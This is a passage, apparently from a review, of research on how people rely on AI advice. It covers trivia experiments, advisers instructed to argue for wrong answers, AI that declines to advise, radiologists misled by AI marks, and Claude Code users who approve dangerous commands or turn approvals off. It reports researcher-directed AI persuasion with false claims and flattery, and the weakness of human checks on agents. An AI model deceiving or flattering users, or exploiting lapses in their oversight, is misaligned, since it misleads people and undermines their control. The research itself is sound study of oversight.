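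In the first experiment, people who asked for advice got a live answer from the model, though about a tenth of requests failed. In the later experiments, they saw one of three answers that the researchers had saved from the first. Half of the participants had money at stake in what the researchers call Studies 2, 3 and 4. Study 3 is the fourth experiment on the list below.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
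|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live answers on request | 35.7% | 6.4% | – | – |
| 1b: saved answers on request | 43.6% | 2.6% | – | – |
| 2: saved answers on request | 17.3% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| 3: saved answers on request | 31.7% | 1.7% | 27.8% | 10.5% |
| 3, with money at stake | 40.7% | 7.8% | 26.9% | 16.0% |
| 4: saved answers shown unasked | 34.5% | 1.2% | 27.1% | 7.2% |
| 4, with money at stake | 39.3% | 7.1% | 27.1% | 14.3% |

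People with AI almost never said "I don't know", and they got far fewer questions right. In Study 3, with no money at stake, people without AI said "I don't know" to about 32 questions in 100 and got 40 wrong. People with AI said it to about two and got 88 wrong. On balance, about 30 of the roughly 47 extra wrong answers replaced an "I don't know", and the other 17 replaced a right answer.

Some of the people who declined to answer may not have been admitting ignorance, because the researchers counted blank replies and random typing as declining, along with "I don't know". A hesitant guess such as "green?" counted as an answer. A bored participant without AI might leave the box empty, whereas one with AI could copy the AI's answer.

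In Study 2, participants rated their confidence after each question. Without AI and with no money at stake, their average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 and 27.6 per cent of their answers were right, so on average they judged their own knowledge well. With AI, their average confidence was 75.9, but only 10 per cent of their answers were right.

### Ten cents a question

Without money at stake, people lost nothing by giving a wrong answer, so they had little reason to decline. In the versions with stakes, they gained $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Answering then made money on average only if the answer was more than 50% likely to be right.

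Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline to answer more often, but that access to AI would weaken this effect. The prediction failed in all three experiments that tested it. In Study 2, money had no detectable effect on how often people declined, with or without AI. The researchers suspected that participants had forgotten the payment rule, so in Study 3 they repeated it before every question. Money then raised the share of questions people declined by 8.9 percentage points without AI and 6.2 points with it. That difference was too small to count as evidence that AI weakened the effect.

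Comparing percentage points may even understate how much money mattered to people with AI, because their rate of declining started so close to zero. Based on the group averages in Study 3, money multiplied the odds of declining by about 5 for people with AI and by about 1.5 for people without it.

With financial incentives, accuracy with AI rose by half in Study 3 and doubled in Study 4, but people using AI still rarely declined to answer. The Next Web's report that the incentives "barely helped" is therefore fair only for declining. The advice was the same with and without money, so people must have used it differently. In Study 3, they asked for it on an average of 4.53 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.27 when it wasn't. In Study 4, they couldn't avoid seeing it, so they must have overridden it more often.

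They still did much worse than people without AI. Under the payment rule, participants with AI in Study 3 lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, while those without it lost about three cents.

Study 4 most resembles a search page with an AI summary at the top, because the AI's answer appeared whether or not people wanted it. Participants declined to answer about as rarely as when they had to request the AI's answer, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to consult the AI.

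### Whether following the AI was sensible

Participants in the study by Marcoccia and colleagues had no way of knowing how often the AI was wrong. The researchers never showed them the model's name, and the paper doesn't mention giving them any information about its accuracy or feedback on answers. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the AI was usually wrong, participants' behaviour can't be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what people can know when they delegate.

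Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) that researchers can judge people's decisions against an ideal only if the experiment gives participants enough information to work out the ideal decision in principle.

What participants already knew about AI would have given them good reason to prefer its answers to their own, if they assumed they were using something like the better-known models. The researchers put the same six questions to three of those models in July 2026 and published the replies. By the researchers' own marking key, ChatGPT and Gemini each got five of the six right, and Claude got at least three.

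Suppose a woman vaguely remembers a blue uniform and gives herself a 30 per cent chance of being right. The AI's answer is yellow, and she thinks its answers are right 75 per cent of the time. With money at stake, she expects to gain 5 cents if she copies the AI, lose 4 cents if she trusts her memory and gain nothing if she declines to answer. Copying is the best choice given what she believes. Her mistake is thinking the AI is right that often, and nothing in the experiment could correct it.

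The confidence ratings fit this explanation. In Study 2, people with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 on average. If they meant this as a percentage chance of being right, it made sense for them to answer rather than decline, but their estimate was badly wrong. The AI seems to have changed what people thought they knew, and may not have changed how sure they needed to be before answering, as Marcoccia and colleagues suggest.

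There is also some evidence of carelessness. Accuracy rose when money was at stake, so some people must have been able to do better than they did without it. Several saved answers also contained clues that the AI was unreliable. In one, Agatha from *The Grand Budapest Hotel* has a pentagram-shaped birthmark on her neck. In the film it is on her face and shaped like Mexico, but only someone who remembered that would notice the mistake.

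At least two of the 18 saved answers, a green turtle and a white uniform with blue trim, contained answers the marking key accepts. If both counted as right, people who copied every answer would have scored about 11 per cent on average, close to what people with AI scored when no money was at stake.

Like Shaw and Nave's, these experiments had no group that got the same answers from another source, so they can't show that the effect is specific to AI. Someone who looks up an answer in a film guide will also stop saying "I don't know".

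### Five conversations with the same adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gave participants a chance to discover how accurate the AI was. In each of its four experiments, each participant had five conversations with the same adviser.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and participants had to say on which day it is half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, though day 5 is tempting. On average, participants got about half the questions right.

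Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

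Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback. The table shows how many people the adviser persuaded in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and type of final question | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
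| 3: participant sure and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: participant sure and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |

In the first two experiments, the final question was one the participant had been very unsure about, and the adviser's answer was right about half the time. In the third, the final question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so anyone who switched answers got it wrong.

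People who received feedback relied much less on an adviser that had been wrong every time. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38 and 48 per cent in the third experiment could easily be due to chance. The third experiment is the best evidence that feedback caused the drop in reliance, because the researchers randomly decided who received it, while the first two experiments ran at different times with different groups of students.

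Even in the first conversation, people usually gave in when the adviser disagreed with them, and feedback mainly taught them when to stop trusting it. In the first experiment, people gave in to the adviser that was always right in 80 per cent of disagreements in the first conversation and 95 per cent in the fourth. For the adviser that was always wrong, the rate fell from 56 to 35 per cent.

Participants didn't learn this fully. In the first experiment, the adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61 per cent of people on the final question. Participants rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, which means many of them must have followed an adviser they considered unreliable. When a question has two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because a person can choose the other answer.

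### What people could learn without feedback

The design made it unusually hard to learn anything without feedback. For each participant's first four conversations, the researchers picked two questions the participant had got right and two they had got wrong, all answered with high confidence. The adviser that was always right and the adviser that was always wrong therefore each agreed with two of the participant's answers and disagreed with two. Without the correct answers, participants couldn't tell from how often an adviser agreed with them whether it was right or wrong.

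An adviser that is always wrong is often easier to spot in ordinary life, because it will keep contradicting a person who is right about most of the things she feels sure of. Jones and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people did learn something about advisers' quality without feedback. They say that balancing agreement and disagreement may have removed one of the clues those people used.

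Participants could still judge the advisers' arguments. In the early conversations of the second experiment, they sided with the always-right adviser in 83 per cent of disagreements and with the always-wrong one in 53 per cent, so they were resisting some of the false claims. But those with the always-wrong adviser didn't conclude that it was unreliable, and in the fifth conversation they followed it as often as other participants followed theirs.

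Across all four experiments, people resisted false arguments better when they were more confident in their own answer. For someone who was 50 per cent confident, the AI was about equally persuasive whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one. At 90 per cent confidence, it was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the right one. People tend to ask an AI about things they don't know well, where they are least able to recognise a bad argument.

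Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves more expert in a subject were not. Flattery was also associated with successful persuasion, even when the researchers looked only at the adviser's opening message. They didn't randomly vary flattery, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment by Yazan and colleagues in which a warmer tone made people agree with wrong answers more often.

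### Feedback can also make people easier to mislead

In the third experiment, the adviser's final answer was always wrong. With feedback, 67 per cent of people gave up a correct answer to follow the previously accurate adviser, compared with 38 per cent without feedback. Feedback protected people from the adviser with a bad record but made them more likely to follow a mistake by the one with a good record.

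It was reasonable for these people to side with the adviser when the two disagreed, even though the adviser was wrong on the final question. Feedback had shown them that the adviser was right on all four earlier questions, and that they had been wrong on two of them despite feeling sure of all four.

People therefore learned about both themselves and the adviser from the feedback, and the experiment can't show which lesson mattered more. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people made judgements with recommendations from an AI whose workings they couldn't see. They got no feedback, and as a group they showed no sign of learning over time. The paper suggests that future experiments could try different kinds of feedback, such as on the AI's accuracy alone, or on both the AI's recommendation and the person's own first judgement.

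An adviser that is always wrong is also much easier to recognise than one that is sometimes wrong. An AI that is wrong on one question in five will get four in a row right about 41 per cent of the time, so even people who saw the correct answer after every conversation would often finish four conversations with no reason to doubt it.

These results help to explain the film experiments. Participants in those experiments answered six questions without learning whether any answer was right, so their continued reliance on the AI is not evidence that they would have ignored its mistakes. If they had seen the correct answers, many would probably have stopped copying the AI after a few questions. It is less clear whether they would have gone back to saying "I don't know", because Jones and colleagues' participants always had to choose one of two answers.

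### Bare hints and human advisers

Some participants in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a message from "the LLM Assistant" stating which answer was correct, without reasons. On the final question, these messages persuaded 17 per cent of people, compared with 42 per cent for conversations.

With feedback, hints persuaded 25 per cent of people if the earlier hints had been right and 6 per cent if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19 and 16 per cent. People can therefore learn to discount a source without having talked to it. The researchers found no clear evidence that a good record increases the persuasiveness of conversations more than that of hints.

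In the fourth experiment, some participants discussed the questions with another participant instead of an AI. The researchers told the human advisers which answer to argue for, as they had with the models, and gave everyone feedback. Over the five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83 per cent of the time and with human advisers 65 per cent.

On the final question, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90 per cent of people, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55 per cent. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

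These results don't show that people trust AI more than a knowledgeable person, because the human advisers were ordinary participants who often argued for an answer they didn't believe. Their typical message was about a quarter as long as the AI's. When they argued for the right answer, they made a false statement in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with about 5 per cent for the AI. A good record may have helped the human advisers less because their explanations were poor.

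The label "AI" doesn't seem to explain the difference either. The researchers didn't tell participants who their adviser was. About half of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI, and they were about as likely to be persuaded as the rest.

Nobody in the four experiments earned money for right answers, and each person had only five short conversations in one sitting. The adviser's answers were also meant to persuade, whereas a chatbot's errors are usually accidental. People may find accidental errors easier or harder to learn from.

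### How common feedback is in research on AI advice

Most experiments on AI advice give people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. Only ten had a condition where participants saw the correct answers. A typical study had one session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback.

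The original review of these studies concluded that people working with AI do worse, on average, than whichever of the two is better alone. Berger and colleagues found that people with AI performed 0.17 standard deviations below the better of the two when participants got no feedback and 0.12 above it when they did, though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

The contrast was greater when the AI also explained its advice. Without feedback, people with AI were then 0.31 below the better of the two, and with feedback they were 0.30 above it. This makes sense if people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations to believe. Without outcomes, a fluent explanation may just make a wrong answer more convincing.

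However, none of the 74 studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Jones and colleagues varied feedback randomly, but they measured persuasion, not whether people and AI did better together.

Both findings limit what experiments without feedback can show about daily life. These experiments may be a fair guide to how people use AI for questions whose answers they never learn, such as most questions about history. They are less informative about programming, where a crash provides feedback within seconds. Financial and medical advice often falls in between, because outcomes come late and have many causes.

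### When the AI itself declines to answer

An AI could give people some of the information they lack by declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong. People might then trust the advice it does give more, or they might lose patience with an adviser that sometimes doesn't answer.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 people who made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had chosen well.

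The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group got AI advice on every decision. The other group saw only the message "No advice available" on two decisions, chosen at random from the third through the sixth. The researchers had told this group that the AI would give advice when it was likely to help. On the last two decisions, the AI advised both groups to choose a different option from their own, and the researchers counted how often participants accepted the advice.

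| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as financially expert (top 30%) | 38.2% accepted | 53.3% accepted |
| Everyone else | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted |

The effect of withholding advice differed significantly between participants who considered themselves expert and those who didn't. Among those who didn't, the fall of about five points could be due to chance. Participants counted as expert if they were confident in their financial skills. The accuracy of their first choices didn't predict how they responded when the AI withheld advice.

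Having an AI that sometimes declined to give advice seems to have kept self-rated experts from accepting its suggestions less often over time. When their first choice was poor and the AI always gave advice, they accepted its suggestion 57 per cent of the time early on and 41 per cent later. With an AI that sometimes declined, the rate was 61 per cent before the first refusal and 67 per cent afterwards.

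Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice tires confident people because they have to keep comparing it with their own judgement. Self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined to give advice (2.1 versus 2.6 on a five-point scale). But the researchers estimate that this reduced effort raised acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, out of a 15-point difference.

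Another possible explanation is the advice given to the comparison group, which always received it. Each decision had two equally good options. On two decisions in the middle of the experiment, the AI advised even people in this group who had already chosen one good option to switch to the other. Confident people may have found this pointless and begun to ignore the AI. The researchers found no link between how often the AI disagreed with self-rated experts and how often those experts later accepted its advice, but the whole experiment included only 115 self-rated experts, so they could have missed a link.

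All of the AI's advice was good, so accepting more of it could only help or make no difference. Self-rated experts in the group whose AI sometimes declined to give advice made better final choices. If some of the advice had been wrong, accepting more of it could have led people to adopt more errors.

The AI also declined at random, so users couldn't tell from its refusals which questions were hard. An AI that declined only when it was likely to be wrong would help users more. In the film experiments, it would have left people to rely on their memories. People without AI declined up to 44 per cent of the questions but still got more right than people with AI did.

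## Checking AI output at work: office staff, radiologists and users of AI agents

People in the experiments on puzzles, films and financial choices usually spent one session with an unfamiliar AI and lost little by being wrong. At work, people tend to know more about the subject and use the same tools for months. If they overlook an error, they may lose a client or miss a cancer. They also have deadlines, and colleagues who may catch their mistakes.

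### What office staff report

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used tools such as ChatGPT at work at least once a week. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, asked each person for three real examples of tasks they had done with AI. They kept 936, ranging from a leaflet for diabetic patients to the programme of a concert. For each example, participants answered three sets of questions:

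- whether they had done any critical thinking (yes or no), and why
- how confident they were, from 1 to 5, in their own ability to do the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their ability to evaluate its output
- whether the AI had changed the effort needed for six mental activities, such as recalling facts, breaking down a problem and judging quality

Participants reported thinking critically in 555 examples, or 59 per cent. They did so less often when they were confident in the AI and more often when confident in themselves. The table converts the survey's estimates into odds.

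| One point more confidence in | Odds of reporting critical thinking |
|---|---|
| The AI's ability to do the task | About 50% lower |
| One's own ability to do the task | About 30% higher |
| One's own ability to evaluate the output | About 36% higher |

Halving the odds would lower a 59 per cent chance of critical thinking to about 42 per cent. Once the researchers accounted for how confident people were in AI on the particular task, people's general trust in AI made no detectable difference.

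Sometimes checking may not have been worth the effort. One participant asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound more professional, knew the tool could do this easily, and never thought about checking.

Other reasons for not checking are more worrying. Of the 319 participants, 58 said they had trouble judging the AI's answers, often because they didn't know the subject well enough. Another 44 said they lacked time, including a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk being fired. Eleven, including a marketing writer whose colleagues verified the text, said checking wasn't their job. Some of these people had little to gain from checking even if their employer had a lot to lose from errors, as in the model by Huang and colleagues.

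When people did check, they mostly used their own methods. In their written answers, 125 described testing the output against clear requirements, such as whether code ran, and 114 described comparing it with other sources or with what they already knew. Only 23 mentioned examining the sources the AI had cited. Similarly, in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people ran their own searches and hardly ever followed the chatbot's links.

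### From doing the work to overseeing it

For each of the six mental activities, people said AI had reduced the effort in most examples. Effort fell least often for judging quality, which took less effort in 55 per cent of examples and more in 16 per cent. Each of the other five activities took more effort in only about 4 or 5 per cent of examples.

Lee and colleagues conclude from the written answers that people who use AI spend less effort gathering information and more verifying it. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to find relevant laws, for example, had to spend time checking that it hadn't invented any. People also spend less time solving problems themselves and more fitting the AI's solutions to their needs. The researchers describe the overall change as a move from carrying out tasks to "stewardship", which means directing the AI, judging its work and remaining responsible for the result.

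These answers show how people see their work, but the researchers didn't examine the work itself, so the survey can't show whether people who skipped a check let an error through. It also can't show that confidence in AI causes people to think less. Thinking less could also be the cause, because people who never check will find few errors to shake their confidence. An easy task could make someone both confident in the AI and less inclined to think hard, and the researchers didn't measure how difficult the tasks were.

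Participants also sometimes confused using less effort with doing less critical thinking, especially when they were happy with the AI's answer. "Less effort" could mean that the AI supported their thinking, replaced it, or only saved them typing. Before answering, they all read examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of an email, which may have made them more willing to say they had thought critically. About 72 per cent were under 35, and all used AI regularly.

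The survey is therefore not evidence that office workers have become worse at thinking. To find out whether checking at work catches errors, researchers need tasks with known answers, such as the one Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave to management consultants or the many available in radiology.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (X-rays of the breast). Each came with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard label for how suspicious the image looks. The radiologists believed an AI had made the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

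| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least experienced radiologists changed about 20 per cent of the right suggestions and corrected about 20 per cent of the wrong ones, so there is little sign that they could tell them apart. The most experienced changed about 18 per cent of the right ones and corrected 45.5 per cent of the wrong ones. (Radiologists may also have rejected a wrong suggestion and then chosen another wrong category, which these figures don't show.)

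The most experienced group had been practising for more than 15 years on average. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch said it was surprising that the suggestions affected even them.

The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the experiment doesn't show how many mistakes they would have made alone. A wrong suggestion may have matched what the radiologist already thought, as with the tempting answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

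### Cancers that a real AI missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested mammogram readers with a commercial AI product and real mistakes it had made. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the AI. Six weeks later they read them again with the AI, which marked suspicious areas and gave each a score. The researchers had deliberately included many of the AI's errors: 14 cancers it had missed, and 14 women without cancer whose images it had marked.

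When reading alone, the median reader caught 71 per cent of the cancers that the AI missed, but caught only 39 per cent of them when reading with the AI. The students in Skitka's study made the same kind of omission error when their monitoring aid raised no alarm.

Without the AI, readers correctly cleared only 21 per cent of the healthy women whose images it had wrongly marked, but with the AI they cleared 39 per cent. This effect was less expected, because they would have cleared fewer if they had simply followed its marks.

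Low AI scores may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy woman's images, which the AI had marked with scores of 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to call her back when they read without the AI, but only two did when they read with it. Alternatively, readers may have been less willing to call anyone back the second time, which would lower both the share of cancers caught and the number of false alarms. The experiment can't rule this out because everyone read without the AI first.

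Eye tracking gives weaker evidence of reduced attention. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. That difference is less than one fixation over 25 seconds, which seems too small to account for a fall of 32 percentage points. Pesapane nonetheless writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the eye tracking explained the mechanism and that the visual search "contracted".

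AI can also help radiologists look in the right place. RSNA describes an eye-tracking study by Gommers and colleagues, in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. The radiologists were more accurate with AI and spent longer looking at areas with real lesions, and there was no evidence that total reading time changed. This is compatible with the study by Taib and colleagues, because a mark on a real lesion helps a radiologist find it, but an image with no marks may be falsely reassuring. The overall benefit depends on how often each happens, and Taib and colleagues chose cases with far more AI errors than a screening clinic would see.

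### Combining an AI's reading with one's own

Radiologists may gain nothing even from an AI that is better than most of them. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays and estimate the probability of various problems. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's estimates and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. They compared the answers with the combined judgement of five chest specialists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test.

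The AI, a model published in 2019, was more accurate by this standard than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates narrowed the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by about 18 per cent, but didn't improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy rose when the AI rated a problem as very unlikely and fell when the AI's estimate was uncertain. It also rose for radiologists who would have been unsure alone, and fell for those who would have been confident that nothing was wrong. Offering some participants a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to these effects.

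Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes that together fit this pattern. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of a problem at 30 per cent. The AI then flags the image. Across all patients, it flags people with the problem three times as often as people without it. But it reacts to the same shadow she noticed, so among patients with such a shadow, it flags those with the problem only 1.2 times as often. The radiologist should therefore multiply her odds by 1.2, not 3.

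| How she uses the AI's flag | Her new estimate |
|---|---|
| Correctly, allowing for the shared shadow | 34% |
| As independent evidence, at full weight | 56% |
| As independent evidence, at half weight | 43% |

In the last row she gives the flag less weight than independent evidence would deserve, yet still ends up too sure that there is a problem. If she orders further tests whenever her estimate is above 40 per cent, the AI has led her to order tests the patient doesn't need. This helps to reconcile the experiment with Dratsch's, because people can underuse an AI in general and still let it mislead them in particular cases. Agarwal and colleagues show in a model that the AI's help could not make radiologists' decisions worse if they only underweighted it and otherwise combined the evidence correctly, so the harm comes from counting the same evidence twice.

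Reduced effort is a less likely explanation. In Chen and colleagues' example, a doctor gave her patients worse care because the AI's advice made her stop investigating. But the radiologists in Agarwal's study took about 4 per cent longer with the AI, although they must have spent part of that time reading its estimates.

The researchers calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's estimate. That result applies to this AI and these diagnoses, and a better AI or better training could change it.

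### How far expertise protects

Several other experiments have compared experienced and inexperienced readers. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* covers one led by Pesapane, in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms and the researchers secretly altered 30 per cent of the AI's advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on a test in which nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans, some with false AI alarms. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared students with qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays.

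| Experiment | Effect of wrong AI advice | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Still chose the correct category | 19.8% | 45.5% |
| Pesapane's experiment | Followed the altered advice | 41.7% | 30.0% |
| Brain scans | Fall in scans rated unremarkable | 40 points | None |
| Radiography | Fall in accuracy | 9.6% | 4.3% |

The experienced group did better in all four experiments, but the brain-scan experiment was the only one in which it showed no effect. The groups were small. Pesapane's experiment had two radiologists at each level of experience, and the gap between 41.7 and 30.0 per cent is the difference between 25 and 18 cases out of 60. The brain-scan figures come from 30 readings per group.

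Experience probably helps mainly because experts more often know the right answer already. But experts may not gain more from AI overall. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis of their much larger experiment, which found that a radiologist's characteristics and unaided performance did not predict whether AI would help. The benefit of experience also depends on keeping one's skill, which some doctors may lose after relying on AI for months.

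Inexperienced doctors may become more confident in a judgement without looking again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Sometimes they kept their original category and changed only their confidence in it, mainly because, they said, they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

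### Approving an agent's actions one by one

Radiologists check one AI reading at a time, whereas users of AI agents may have to check every step of a long task. Agents take actions such as editing files and running commands. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to require users to approve each action by default.

Such requests can come dozens or hundreds of times a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A programmer who gets 200 and needs ten seconds to read each one properly would spend about 33 minutes a day reading them, spread over 200 interruptions to her other work. Clicking "yes" without reading takes about a second and almost always has the same result, because nearly every command is harmless.

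Users approved 97 per cent of these requests. This alone doesn't show that they were careless, because someone who reads every request will also approve nearly all of them if nearly all are safe. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which suggests that they give plans more thought, though people can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. They have few such preferences about routine commands.

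A test that showed people a dangerous command gives better evidence. Anthropic had an outside company hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Once in each session, an approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it.

About 17 per cent of testers refused the dangerous command when it came early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with the idea that approving requests wears down people's attention. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had already answered 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures early in a session, when more than four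 in five testers approved the command.

The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less reason to read carefully than someone whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most approvals with an automatic check. That check became the default on several plans in August 2026, so many users no longer work in the way the test measured.

### Watching and interrupting

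Many users had stopped approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people used Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for those who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working to when it stops, usually under a minute.

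People may become less vigilant as they get used to the agent, but Anthropic suggests that they instead change how they supervise it, letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder gave less weight to the rise in interruptions, writing in a subheading of its report on the data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

The rise is weaker evidence of active supervision than it seems. A new user can refuse a command when asked to approve it, but someone who has turned approvals off can stop it only by interrupting. Interruptions would therefore rise even if people paid no more attention. The rate is also measured per turn, so if experienced users' turns were twice as long, 9 per cent per turn would mean slightly fewer interruptions than new users make in the same working time.

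Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32 per cent, people supplied missing technical information or a correction. In 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent people already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users had the same mix of reasons, they interrupted to supply information or a correction in about three turns in 100.

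People who reach 750 sessions may also have started out more willing to give the agent freedom than people who stop after ten. If so, experience changed them less than it appears from the figures.

Still, if people who approve every step catch only about one dangerous command in seven, as in the test, they lose little protection by turning approvals off. They may even supervise better if they spend the time they save on checking plans and results. But Anthropic counted how often people interrupted, not how many errors they caught by doing so, and some errors happen too fast to interrupt, such as a command that deletes a folder in less than a second.

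The usage data show that people move from approving an agent's steps to intervening, but not whether they catch more errors as a result. Researchers could test this by planting errors in sessions with and without approvals and counting how many people notice them in time.

### Checking the finished code

Programmers can also let the agent work alone and check its code afterwards. Anthropic describes engineers at Nuro, a company that uses Claude Code, who let agents work overnight and review the finished changes in the morning. A reviewer then has fewer decisions to make and can see how the parts of a change fit together, which is hard to judge from single commands. But the reviewer has more to read at once, and any harmful command has already run.

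People can test code by running it. One participant in Lee and colleagues' survey ran the code Claude had written for a web application, first to check for errors and then to see how it behaved. Running code catches many failures quickly, but a program can run without errors and still give wrong results in situations nobody has tried.

Reading the code can catch some of those problems, but it takes more effort. Another participant made sure to understand how ChatGPT's solution worked, to be able to do it unaided the next time. A third had to check whether the AI's code matched the existing code and then change it to fit, and reported that this "was more effort than just doing it myself in the end".

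## Interfaces designed to make people check

Approval requests in Claude Code let people check every command, but most testers still approved a dangerous one. Designers have tried to encourage better checking by changing what people see next to an answer or how soon they can see the answer. A good design must make people better at telling right advice from wrong (discrimination, measured by d′), not just warier of all advice.

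### Explanations and sources

An explanation could help people catch a wrong answer by exposing flaws in the reasoning, or it could make the answer more convincing. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. The participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong.

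The participants then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, yet their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Checking sources seemed more useful. On a question about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, ChatGPT got the board's size wrong, and one participant noticed only after checking the sources. Over both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases.

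The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with the help of prepared answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three web pages, both, or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | d′ |
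|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

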